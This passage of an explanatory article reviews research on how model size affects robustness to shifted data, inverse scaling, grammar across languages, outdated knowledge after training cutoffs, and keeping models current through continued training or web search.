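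The two teams also enlarged different parts of their models. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept an 18-layer pretrained network fixed and added random combinations of its outputs. This gave the model more capacity to memorize training examples without improving the pretrained features. Pham and colleagues enlarged the pretrained network itself, which probably gave it more accurate features for telling birds apart. If so, a model relying on the birds' real features would have fewer examples to memorize, and relying on the cue would have less of an advantage.

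Language models are pretrained, and their developers rarely have labels for every group that matters, so Pham and colleagues' setup is closer to current practice. But a model with lower average loss may still rely on shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a regression model can reduce its loss on ordinary test data by relying on a misleading cue, because the cue usually works there.

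### Accuracy on shifted data

A model may also meet data from a source it never trained on, such as photographs from a wildlife camera in a new forest. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and tested each on both ordinary and shifted data. On many datasets, one accuracy predicted the other almost exactly:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

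Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants a and b depend on the datasets. For a new version of the ImageNet photo test, this line explained 99.6% of the variance across 219 models. For satellite images, where the shifted test used images from later years and measured accuracy only in the worst region, it explained 98.4%.

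If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy should reach 81.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% should reach 94.8%. The better model makes fewer errors on both, but its error rate on shifted data is about five times its ordinary error rate, compared with about twice for the weaker model. So as models improve, ordinary tests become a worse guide to how often they will fail on other data.

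Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what the line predicts. In this example, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy and 86% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of 4.5 percentage points. In Miller and colleagues' tests on small photographs, changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of data from the same source moved models along the line but not above it. This held for training sets from 1% to 80% of the full size.

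Pretraining on ImageNet changed the line for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help models handle new wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead. Pretraining can help in this way if the data contain information about the kind of shift the model will face.

The image model CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web, was unusually robust to such shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested possible causes separately and ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training objective. The choice of training data explained most of the gain. Developers who collect more data often add new sources, so scaling can improve robustness by making the data more varied,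 even if quantity alone doesn't.

Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data has no linear relationship to accuracy on new data. In a test of tumor detection, models with 95% accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

Less evidence exists on how model size affects language models under such shifts. In *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*, Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral models with 3, 24 and 123 billion parameters to pick out events and time expressions. The larger models handled the change from single sentences to whole documents better, but showed no significant gain when the text changed from news to hospital notes. Every model in the study's wider set missed between 67% and 80% of the events in the notes. Part of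 the problem may be that the notes' annotators counted symptoms, tests and treatments as events, a convention that a larger model couldn't infer from news examples.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Language models can also rely on shortcuts that work for most text. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes an experiment by James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen with more than 900 sentences, including "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". The second sentence is more plausible, but models had trouble predicting suitable endings after "few", and larger models did worse. According to Michaelov, larger models learn the association between squirrels and nuts more strongly, while "few", which reverses it, is relatively uncommon.

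Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, presents 11 tasks that showed it, collected through a public contest, and identifies four likely causes:

- Models repeat memorized text when the prompt tells them to do something else.
- Models imitate undesirable patterns in their training data.
- The task contains an easier task that distracts from the real one.
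- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

The last cause applies to hindsight neglect, a task explained in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In every example in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. The test question then describes a bad bet that won, for example one with a 10% chance of winning $50 and a 90% chance of losing $20. The expected result is a loss of $13, so the correct answer is no, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes answers yes.

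Inverse scaling on a whole task seems uncommon. The contest offered up to $100,000 for first prize, but the organizers awarded no first or second prize because no entry strongly demonstrated real-world consequences. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that accuracy on six of the 11 tasks fell with size at first and then rose again. A plausible explanation is that medium-sized models are just capable enough to pick up the misleading pattern, while larger ones can do the real task. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on all 11 tasks either followed this U shape or stayed flat, though someone had to write a suitable example for each task.

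Larger models can do worse on some questions even when they don't do worse on the benchmark as a whole. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse, between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. On these, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41% to 54%. Selecting problems because larger models failed them exaggerates the gap, since some of those failures will have been due to chance. Longer reasoning at answering time can also reduce accuracy, as it does on tasks constructed for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025).

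### Languages and dialects

Languages provide natural groups for measuring how model size affects the worst-served users. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages. Each question pairs a correct sentence with one containing an agreement error, such as "the points system act", and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for five languages in the Gemma 3 family, before post-training, from the most web text to the least:

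| Language | Pairs tested | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 770 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Estonian | 2,575 | 76.7% | 88.5% | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Northern Kurdish | 544 | 71.0% | 80.9% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Northern Sámi | 2,536 | 66.1% | 69.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% |
| Erzya | 464 | 56.5% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 51.7% |

Scaling nearly closed the gap between English and Estonian and helped a great deal with Northern Kurdish. It didn't help with Erzya, a language related to Finnish and spoken in Russia, though the apparent decline there could be chance. Erzya has at most 10 million tokens in the web collection that Chen and Jumelet used to estimate training data. Google also trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text, so the table shows the combined effect of size and data.

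Reporting the single lowest-scoring group would be misleading here because it can contain very few examples. The 27-billion-parameter model scored lowest on Tupinambá, an extinct language of Brazil, where it got one pair right out of only nine.

Post-training lowered the scores, but by less in larger models. Chen and Jumelet measured the loss as a share of accuracy above chance. In the seven languages with the most web text, the loss fell from 23% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 7% in the largest. In the languages with the least, it fell from 36% to 21%, so the languages with the most text benefited more from scale. Some of the loss may come from the test format, because the post-trained models were given the sentences inside a chat template and the base models were not.

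An average score for one language can also hide failures. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) reports that accuracy on Quebec French grammar generally rises with model size. But on one of the 20 grammatical phenomena it tests, a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters scored 21% and one with 1.7 billion scored 29%, while people scored 84%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model got every question right on another phenomenon.

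*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) attributes part of the gaps in scores between languages to translation errors and details of the evaluation. On one benchmark that leading models nearly solve in English, it found that scores in French were 15% lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% lower for GPT-5. For some models, scores dropped more in French than in Swahili or Telugu, which is hard to explain by a shortage of French training data.

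Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, provide the most controlled evidence. They trained 255 models on three datasets, with compute from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and measured how the ratio of one group's loss to a baseline group's loss changes with scale:

G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

F is the training compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's scaling exponent minus the group's. If the baseline's loss falls with an exponent of 0.12 and the group's with 0.10, ten times the compute lowers both losses by more than a fifth but increases the ratio of the group's loss to the baseline's by about 5%.

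Gaps between academic subjects narrowed. With one dataset, the loss on humanities questions started 29% worse than the loss on science and mathematics questions and ended within 5% of it. With another, it was still 12% worse at the end.

As compute increased, loss on written English fell for every country, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Across ten varieties, loss fell faster for those with more speakers online when researchers collected the test texts. The differences are small. Nigeria's gap widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for each tenfold increase in compute. The largest run in Epoch AI's estimate used about five million times as much compute as Held and colleagues' largest models. If the trend continued that far, Nigeria's gap would widen by another 2% to 5%.

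## Facts that change after training

A model's training data end on some date, but people use the model for months or years afterward, while officeholders change and companies merge. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose cutoff it puts at September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, the governor at the cutoff, instead of Josh Shapiro. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, it named Toshiba instead of Sharp, although Sharp had been the owner for more than two years by the cutoff.

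These two errors have different causes. Shapiro took office after the cutoff, so the training data contain no report of it. A model of any size might predict that event, but it can't recall it from those data.

The Dynabook fact changed well before the training cutoff. Most text about the company probably dates from when Toshiba owned it, so the old answer appears more often in the training data than the new one.

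A third cause is that the training data contain relatively little about events from the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. Suppose an event leads to 100 web pages in its first month and ten in each later month. In data that end in December 2024, an event from January 2023 would have 330 pages and one from December 2024 would have 100. Scaling can help here because larger models learn facts from fewer mentions.

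### Loss on text from later years

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, ran the first clear test of how well models predict text from after their cutoff. They trained pairs of models with 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model's data ended in September 2017, and the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. They tested both models on other documents from 2018 and 2019 and reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

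| Test text | Perplexity, current model | Perplexity, stale model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap between the models trained on older text and the more current ones grew with each month of test text. It grew most for names and numbers, and more for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics.

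Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a stale model with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than the smaller one. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the smaller stale model's, but it fell behind at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller current model beat it on both news collections. This comparison covers a narrow range of sizes, so a much larger model might still fall behind more slowly.

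A much larger stale model could also catch up on average perplexity without learning anything new about the world. If each 60% increase in size kept lowering perplexity by 5.5%, a stale model a little over three times as large would make up even the 16% gap, but much of that gain would come from words unrelated to recent events. On 287 words that had become common only recently, such as "Novichok", the smaller stale model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 overall. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document, because the model had no way to expect it. It was only 76 the second time if the first was still within the text the model could read, because the model could then copy the word.

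Questions about facts showed the same contrast. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held various government posts in 2019, and accuracy fell substantially as the training cutoff moved back from 2019 towards 2012. But when they supplied a news article from 2009 and asked questions about it, a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on data up to the end of 2009.

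*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026) extends the loss measurements to web text from 2013 to 2025. The researchers trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three large web collections. They tested every model on every year and subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. This excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year than when it came before. This matters because people always use a model after its training.

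Some of this drift comes from changes in how the data was collected rather than changes in the world. In 2017, Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct sites in the collections doubled or tripled. All the models were the same size, so the study can't show whether larger ones would lose less.

### Flat curves on fast-changing questions

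The best-known test of how current knowledge varies with model size, *FRESHLLMS* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), is now three years old. It introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions sorted by how often their answers change. "What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping?" has a permanent answer. The number of vehicle models Tesla sells changes every few years, and Brad Pitt's most recent film changes within a year or so. In April 2023, Vu and colleagues put 500 of the questions to models with 770 million to 540 billion parameters, none of which could search the web.

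On fast-changing questions, accuracy hardly rose with size. GPT-4 generally did best on questions about fast-changing or recent facts but never exceeded 15%, as expected if most of the answers had changed since the cutoff. Some correct answers may also have been lucky. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was also the latest winner when Vu and colleagues wrote their questions, so a model with data up to 2021 could answer correctly from out-of-date knowledge.

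Models can behave very differently even when accuracy barely changes with scale. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT only 16%, so ChatGPT gave users many more stale or invented answers. Post-training probably explains both this difference and the results on questions with a false premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play. Accuracy on these questions stayed between 0% and 1.6% for the T5 and PaLM families at every size, while OpenAI's assistants reached 26% to 43% under the stricter of two marking schemes.

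### Current cutoffs and release dates

Developers' product pages show how old a model's data are when it reaches users. The cutoffs below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Models overview*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The cutoff for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra* in the software directory TrustList, and its release date matches that of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The date for GPT-6 Astra is the announcement date in another directory, LLM Reference.

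| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Age of newest data at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | About 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months |

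A newer model isn't always more up to date. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 as the cutoff for three successive models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5).

The cutoff doesn't depend on size either. Anthropic lists the same June 2026 date for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, although Haiku's lowest input price is one eightieth of Fable's. Small models are also cheaper to retrain.

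### Knowledge that fades before the cutoff

A model's stated cutoff gives only the date its training data ends, and its knowledge may become sparse well before then. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then searched for dates at which a model's average score dropped abruptly, with no preset number of drops.

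Grok-4 averaged 1.67 on events up to November 2024, its stated cutoff, and then declined quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Its developer states a cutoff of January 2025, which fits the second drop but doesn't indicate the first. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had only one drop, in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff.

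Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drops, which they call partial cutoffs, may mark the end of one training phase, with less data added later. This may be true of some models, but their results suggest another explanation. For 12 of the 35 models, the first drop came in February 2023. Nine companies made those 12 models, and they are unlikely to have all finished a training phase with data from the same month. The benchmark's questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text that all the companies collect may have changed. Grok-4 shows no such drop, so the later questions weren't impossible.

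The benchmark also allows a good comparison of model sizes, because Google states the same cutoff, August 2024, for the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The larger model averaged 1.11 on events up to February 2023, 0.88 on events from then until May 2024, and 0.13 after that. The smaller one averaged 0.36 until January 2024 and 0.14 afterwards. The larger model knew much more about the period their data covered well, but it scored no better on later events. It did give fewer wrong answers about those events, because it declined 46% of the questions, compared with 13% for the smaller model.

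Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace such a test, because the answer can be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, almost three years too early. That was GPT-3.5's cutoff, and early ChatGPT answers often mentioned it. Many of those answers probably ended up on the web and then in later models' training data. If so, GPT-OSS-120B's answer is out of date in the same way as the answer that Toshiba owns Dynabook.

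### When old mentions outnumber new ones

An old answer can remain more common than the new one in data that contain both. Suppose a town's mayor, Alvarez, served for eight years, and 50 web pages a year named her as mayor. Her successor, Brandt, is now named on 50 pages a year, while ten a year still name Alvarez because nobody has updated them. One year after the change, the web has 410 pages naming Alvarez as mayor and 50 naming Brandt.

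A model lowers its loss by matching its probabilities to the text. After the words "The mayor of the town is", with no sign of the date, the best prediction gives Brandt 50/460, or 11%. A larger model that comes closer to this ideal will still name Alvarez. The effect of more data depends on which data the developers add:

| Training data | Pages for Alvarez | Pages for Brandt | Brandt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
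| Web pages up to one year after the change | 410 | 50 | 11% |
| Ten times as many pages from the same years | 4,100 | 500 | 11% |
| The original pages and 500 old newspaper articles | 910 | 50 | 5% |
| The original pages and the next four years' | 450 | 250 | 36% |
| The last year's pages only | 10 | 50 | 83% |

Adding data raises Brandt's share only if her share of the added data is larger than her share of the existing data. Adding old archives therefore reinforces the outdated answer. Even with new pages arriving every year, Brandt's share does not match Alvarez's until ten years after she takes office, which is longer than Alvarez served.

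Training on ten times as many pages from the same years doesn't change Brandt's share of the mentions, but 500 mentions instead of 50 make a model much more likely to store her name at all. It can then give the right answer if it also learns to use the date. Brandt has 83% of the mentions in pages written in the last year, so a model that reads "in 2026" and draws on recent pages should name her. Larger models generally make better use of context, so greater size could help in this way with facts that changed before the cutoff. Including the date doesn't always work, at least in small models: Llama-2-7B-Chat still named Toshiba when the question about Dynabook specified the year 2020.

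Real training data contain a lot of old text. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues measured models' loss on dated versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The date with the lowest loss is sometimes called the effective cutoff. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it differed from the stated cutoff because web archives are full of outdated copies and developers' filters fail to remove near-duplicates. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues applied the method to newer models and compared it with their own test. They had base models continue "In 2019 there" and the same phrase with many other years. A past-tense verb implies that the year is over, so the first year for which "is" or "will" is more likely than "was" shows which year the model treats as the present.

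| Model | End of training data | Date of best-predicted Wikipedia text | Current year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
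| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Across 13 models, estimates based on verb tense came within ten months of the end of the training data on average, while the Wikipedia method was off by 2.7 years. Van Adrichem and colleagues treat this gap as a weakness of the older Wikipedia method, but it is also useful evidence about stale facts. Nearly every page in the training data affects how a model uses tense, but what the model knows about a particular subject depends on which pages it saw and which versions of them. OLMo 2 can therefore treat 2023 or 2024 as the present and still predict Wikipedia's 2018 text better than text from any other year. The larger model in each pair did no better on the Wikipedia measure, and in the Llama pair it was 18 months further behind.

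If old text is the problem, developers could leave some of it out. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all the web text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text usually had lower perplexity on the following year's web pages and medical abstracts, but had no clear advantage on abstracts from other sciences. Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping old data but sampling it less often as it ages, which would also preserve rare facts that only old pages mention.

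### Which later facts a model can predict

Larger models might still do better on events after the cutoff by predicting them. A model with data up to June 2026 can calculate when the next leap year falls and infer that most countries will have the same capital in December. But scaling can't make predictions more accurate than the information available at the cutoff allows. If the best forecast from that information gives the most likely answer a 60% chance, no model can be expected to answer such questions correctly more than 60% of the time.

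For the holder of a post, the simplest forecast is that nothing has changed. If a post changes hands every m years on average, and is equally likely to do so at any time, the chance that the answer still holds after t years is

e^(−t/m)

With an average term of five years, 82% of the names are still right after one year and 67% after two. For football coaches who last 18 months on average, the figures are 51% and 26%.

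A capable model could improve on this by using details of particular cases. Pennsylvania doesn't allow its governors a third consecutive term, and Wolf was already in his second. A model with data up to September 2022 therefore had enough information to rule him out for 2024, and could have named Shapiro as one of the two main candidates to succeed him. Llama-2-7B-Chat's mistake was partly a failure to reason. Elbadry and colleagues also asked who would coach Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, which nothing written by September 2022 could have settled.

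Scheduled events, steady trends and contests with few possible outcomes are at least partly predictable, while deaths, scandals and the names of people nobody has heard of yet mostly aren't. Pęzik and colleagues tried to keep only questions about unpredictable facts. For example, they rejected a question about the date of the Jewish New Year in 2022 and accepted one about the date of an actor's death. One model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which they attributed to guesses and marking errors. Because the benchmark excludes most of what a model could predict, Gemma 3's equal scores after the cutoff are not evidence against larger models predicting better. Lazaridou and colleagues have come closest to a direct test, finding that a 60% larger model became outdated at about the same rate as the smaller one.

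To predict anything, a model also has to account for the time that has passed since its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a year in the prompt changed the current year a model gave in 94.6% of 351 attempts, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. A user who supplies today's date therefore can't assume that the model will apply it throughout its output.

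A model's internal activity may indicate that an answer is outdated even when the model can't predict the new one. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to detect facts that had changed since the training cutoff, using dated records of heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. They tested it on facts it hadn't seen, and only on questions about years after the cutoff, so that it couldn't identify changed facts just from a late year in the question. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the classifier ranked them correctly 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's confidence or consistency were right 49% to 56% of the time, about the same as guessing, because models often repeat outdated answers confidently.

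The models can't have stored events that happened after training, so the classifier probably detects which facts tend to change. A comparison with a rule based on how often such facts change supports this. A user who could check only a fifth of the answers would find 63% of the stale ones with the classifier and 49% with the rule. The signal doesn't seem to get stronger with model size, since the classifier ranked 83% of pairs correctly for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 80% for the 9-billion-parameter one.

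## Keeping a model current by retraining and search

Developers can add facts from after a model's training cutoff by training a new model from scratch on data that includes recent text, training the existing model further on such text, or letting it search the web before it answers.

| | Full retraining | Continued training | Search when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Old and new text together | New text, usually mixed with some old text | Search results, placed beside the question |
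| What changes | Everything, since the model is new | The existing parameters | Only the text the model reads |
| Cost | A whole training run each time | A fraction of a training run | Extra computation for every answer |
| Main weakness | Already months out of date at release | Can overwrite older knowledge | The model may miss or misuse the right page |

### Retraining and continued training

Researchers use full retraining as the standard for judging update methods that need less compute. The model learns old and new text together, so learning the new text doesn't overwrite what it learned from the old. But each retraining of a model like Chinchilla would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, plus post-training.

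By the end of a model's original training, the update steps are so small that continued training hardly adapts it to new text. Larger steps let the model learn again but can also erase what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems by raising the step size, lowering it again, and mixing in some of the old training text, a practice known as replay. With 5% replay, models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters adapted to a second English collection and did about as well as models retrained on both collections. Adding German took 25% replay.

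That was a single update, whereas *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated eleven years of updates. The researchers ran more than 150 experiments on models with 1 or 3 billion parameters, using 114 crawls of the public web, one at a time and in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained each model on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, then split the rest of its training budget equally among the other 113. For comparison, they also retrained a model from scratch seven times, about once for every two years of crawls.

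The table shows the loss of the 3-billion-parameter models minus the loss of a model trained from scratch on all the crawls, in nats. A negative number means a lower loss.

| Method | Total training tokens | Older crawls | Latest crawl | Future crawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, with smaller steps each year | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
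| Equal share for every crawl so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Seven retrainings | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Continued training with half replayed data and shrinking steps did almost as well as retraining when tested on older crawls and better on the latest ones, while using 2.6 times less compute. Monthly updates explain part of this advantage, since a model retrained every two years is out of date for most of that time. The continued model had also seen 440 billion tokens by the end, twice as many as the last retrained model. At equal token counts, retraining gave a lower loss. Continued training would save less compute if a developer planned fewer than seven retrainings.

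Without replay, the models forgot a lot of older web text. Their excess loss on it was 0.082 nats, or about 8.5% higher perplexity. They forgot much less about Wikipedia facts that hadn't changed, probably because later crawls repeat them. Larger models forgot only slightly less. In runs with 220 billion tokens and no replay, the excess loss on older crawls was 0.079 nats at 1 billion parameters and 0.072 at 3 billion. Using 50% replay cut both figures by about two thirds.

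Replay can also hurt a model by giving old text too much weight. It improved predictions on mathematics questions but worsened them on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and on the documentation for PyTorch, a software library released in 2016. For the current PyTorch documentation, excess loss rose from −0.002 nats without replay to 0.119 when every past crawl had an equal share, because many of those crawls were older than the library. No single replay share therefore suits every subject.

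Li and colleagues measured mostly loss, because accuracy scores were too noisy at this scale. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead tested models on questions drawn from daily news. They first continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 25% of true-or-false answers about events after the cutoff went from wrong to right and 13% went from right to wrong. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 16% and 14%. Across 191 comparisons, models lost about 0.6 right answers for each additional one they gained. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since random guessing gets half of all true-or-false questions right.

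Gains depended less on model size than on how much training the model had already received. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and OLMo 2 on about 4 trillion. The families differ in other ways too, so this is only a correlation.

The main update dataset had only 6 billion tokens, 1/2,500 of Llama 3.1's original training data. A broader set of 40 billion tokens worked barely better. Updating changed average scores on thirteen general tests by less than a percentage point.

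It's less clear how many new facts the models learned. Their average F1, an accuracy-like score from 0 to 1, rose by 0.043 on questions about events after the cutoff and by 0.028 on questions from pages published after the new training data ended. Öncel and colleagues take the second gain as evidence against memorization, but it also suggests that much of the first came from general familiarity with recent news, not from learning the particular events.

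### Search when answering

FreshPrompt, which Vu and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with their FreshQA questions, was an early demonstration that search could do much better. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It sends the user's question to Google as written, collects short extracts from the results with their sources and dates, and puts them in the prompt from oldest to newest. The prompt also includes five worked examples of how to compare extracts and find the most current answer.

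With 15 extracts, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 79.0% under lenient grading and from 28.6% to 77.6% under strict grading, which rejected answers that contained any false or outdated statement. GPT-4 often made such statements without search. On fast-changing questions, its strict score rose from 12% to 61%. No increase in model size had come close to this, but about two in five of its answers to those questions were still wrong.

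Newer models with search are usually right on simple lookups. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after February 2026, such as footballers' clubs and company results. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, answered 24 of 103 questions correctly without search. With its built-in search, 93.5% of its answers were correct, excluding questions it declined.

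Questions that need several steps or careful comparison of sources are harder. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on 144 such questions about fast-changing facts. The commercial models they tested are at least a generation behind current ones.

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
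|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 11.8% | 16.0% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 16.0% | 29.2% | 13.2 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 18.8% | 31.2% | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |

These scores understate accuracy in everyday use, because 64 of the questions come from *SealQA*, whose writers revised each question until leading models failed it. On the FreshQA questions alone, GPT-5.4 scored 86% with search.

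Search helps with rare facts in a similar way. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1% on the short questions in SimpleQA. About 3% of that test's reference answers may be wrong. Fan and colleagues then wrote 950 harder opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, and required models to cite sources in most of these subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without search and 30% with it. An answer could fail because its source didn't exist or didn't support the claim, and search is better at preventing the first problem than the second.

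Search adds computation to every answer. Reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6, so an update on 6 billion tokens uses about as much computation as reading 18 billion tokens of search results. An assistant that reads 10,000 tokens per answer reaches that total after 1.8 million answers, which a popular service can produce within a day. Search can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones.

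### How models go wrong with the right page in reach

Enrique Lores became PayPal's chief executive in March 2026. In one test that August, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss held the job. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly confirmed that he did, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

Across seven model configurations given identical search results, answers were stale 6.4% of the time when based only on the extracts and 1.3% of the time when the model opened a page and cited it. Weaker models opened fewer pages, so this gap alone doesn't prove that reading helps. In a more convincing test, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the relevant page itself, but none when the page was already in the prompt.

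Hu and colleagues tested where searches failed. When a model gave a wrong answer, they ran it again with only the pages that contained the right answer. If it then succeeded, they put the other pages back to see whether those pages had misled it. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, misusing the retrieved evidence was a bigger problem than failing to find it, mainly because of conflicting pages.

Outdated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score less than other misleading pages did. The model scored 70.8% with only the right pages and 64.6% when outdated ones accompanied them. Its score fell to 55.6% when the mix also included pages that answered a slightly different question, and to 43.1% when it included invented claims and old claims with new dates. For example, if a question about who has won Album of the Year most often also covers sound engineers, a page that answers it only for artists can mislead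 a model. Choosing the newest page doesn't help in such cases, because the misleading page may be newer.

### What size adds to search

A larger model might write better search queries, but most tests score only the final answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gave every model the same search engine, and the best performer, Gemini 3 Pro, searched less often than other top models. It may have written better queries or known more from the start. FreshPrompt removes differences in queries by always searching for the user's exact words. With five extracts each, GPT-4 scored 70.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.0%, although they were less than three points apart without search. Most of GPT-4's advantage must therefore have come from how it used the results.

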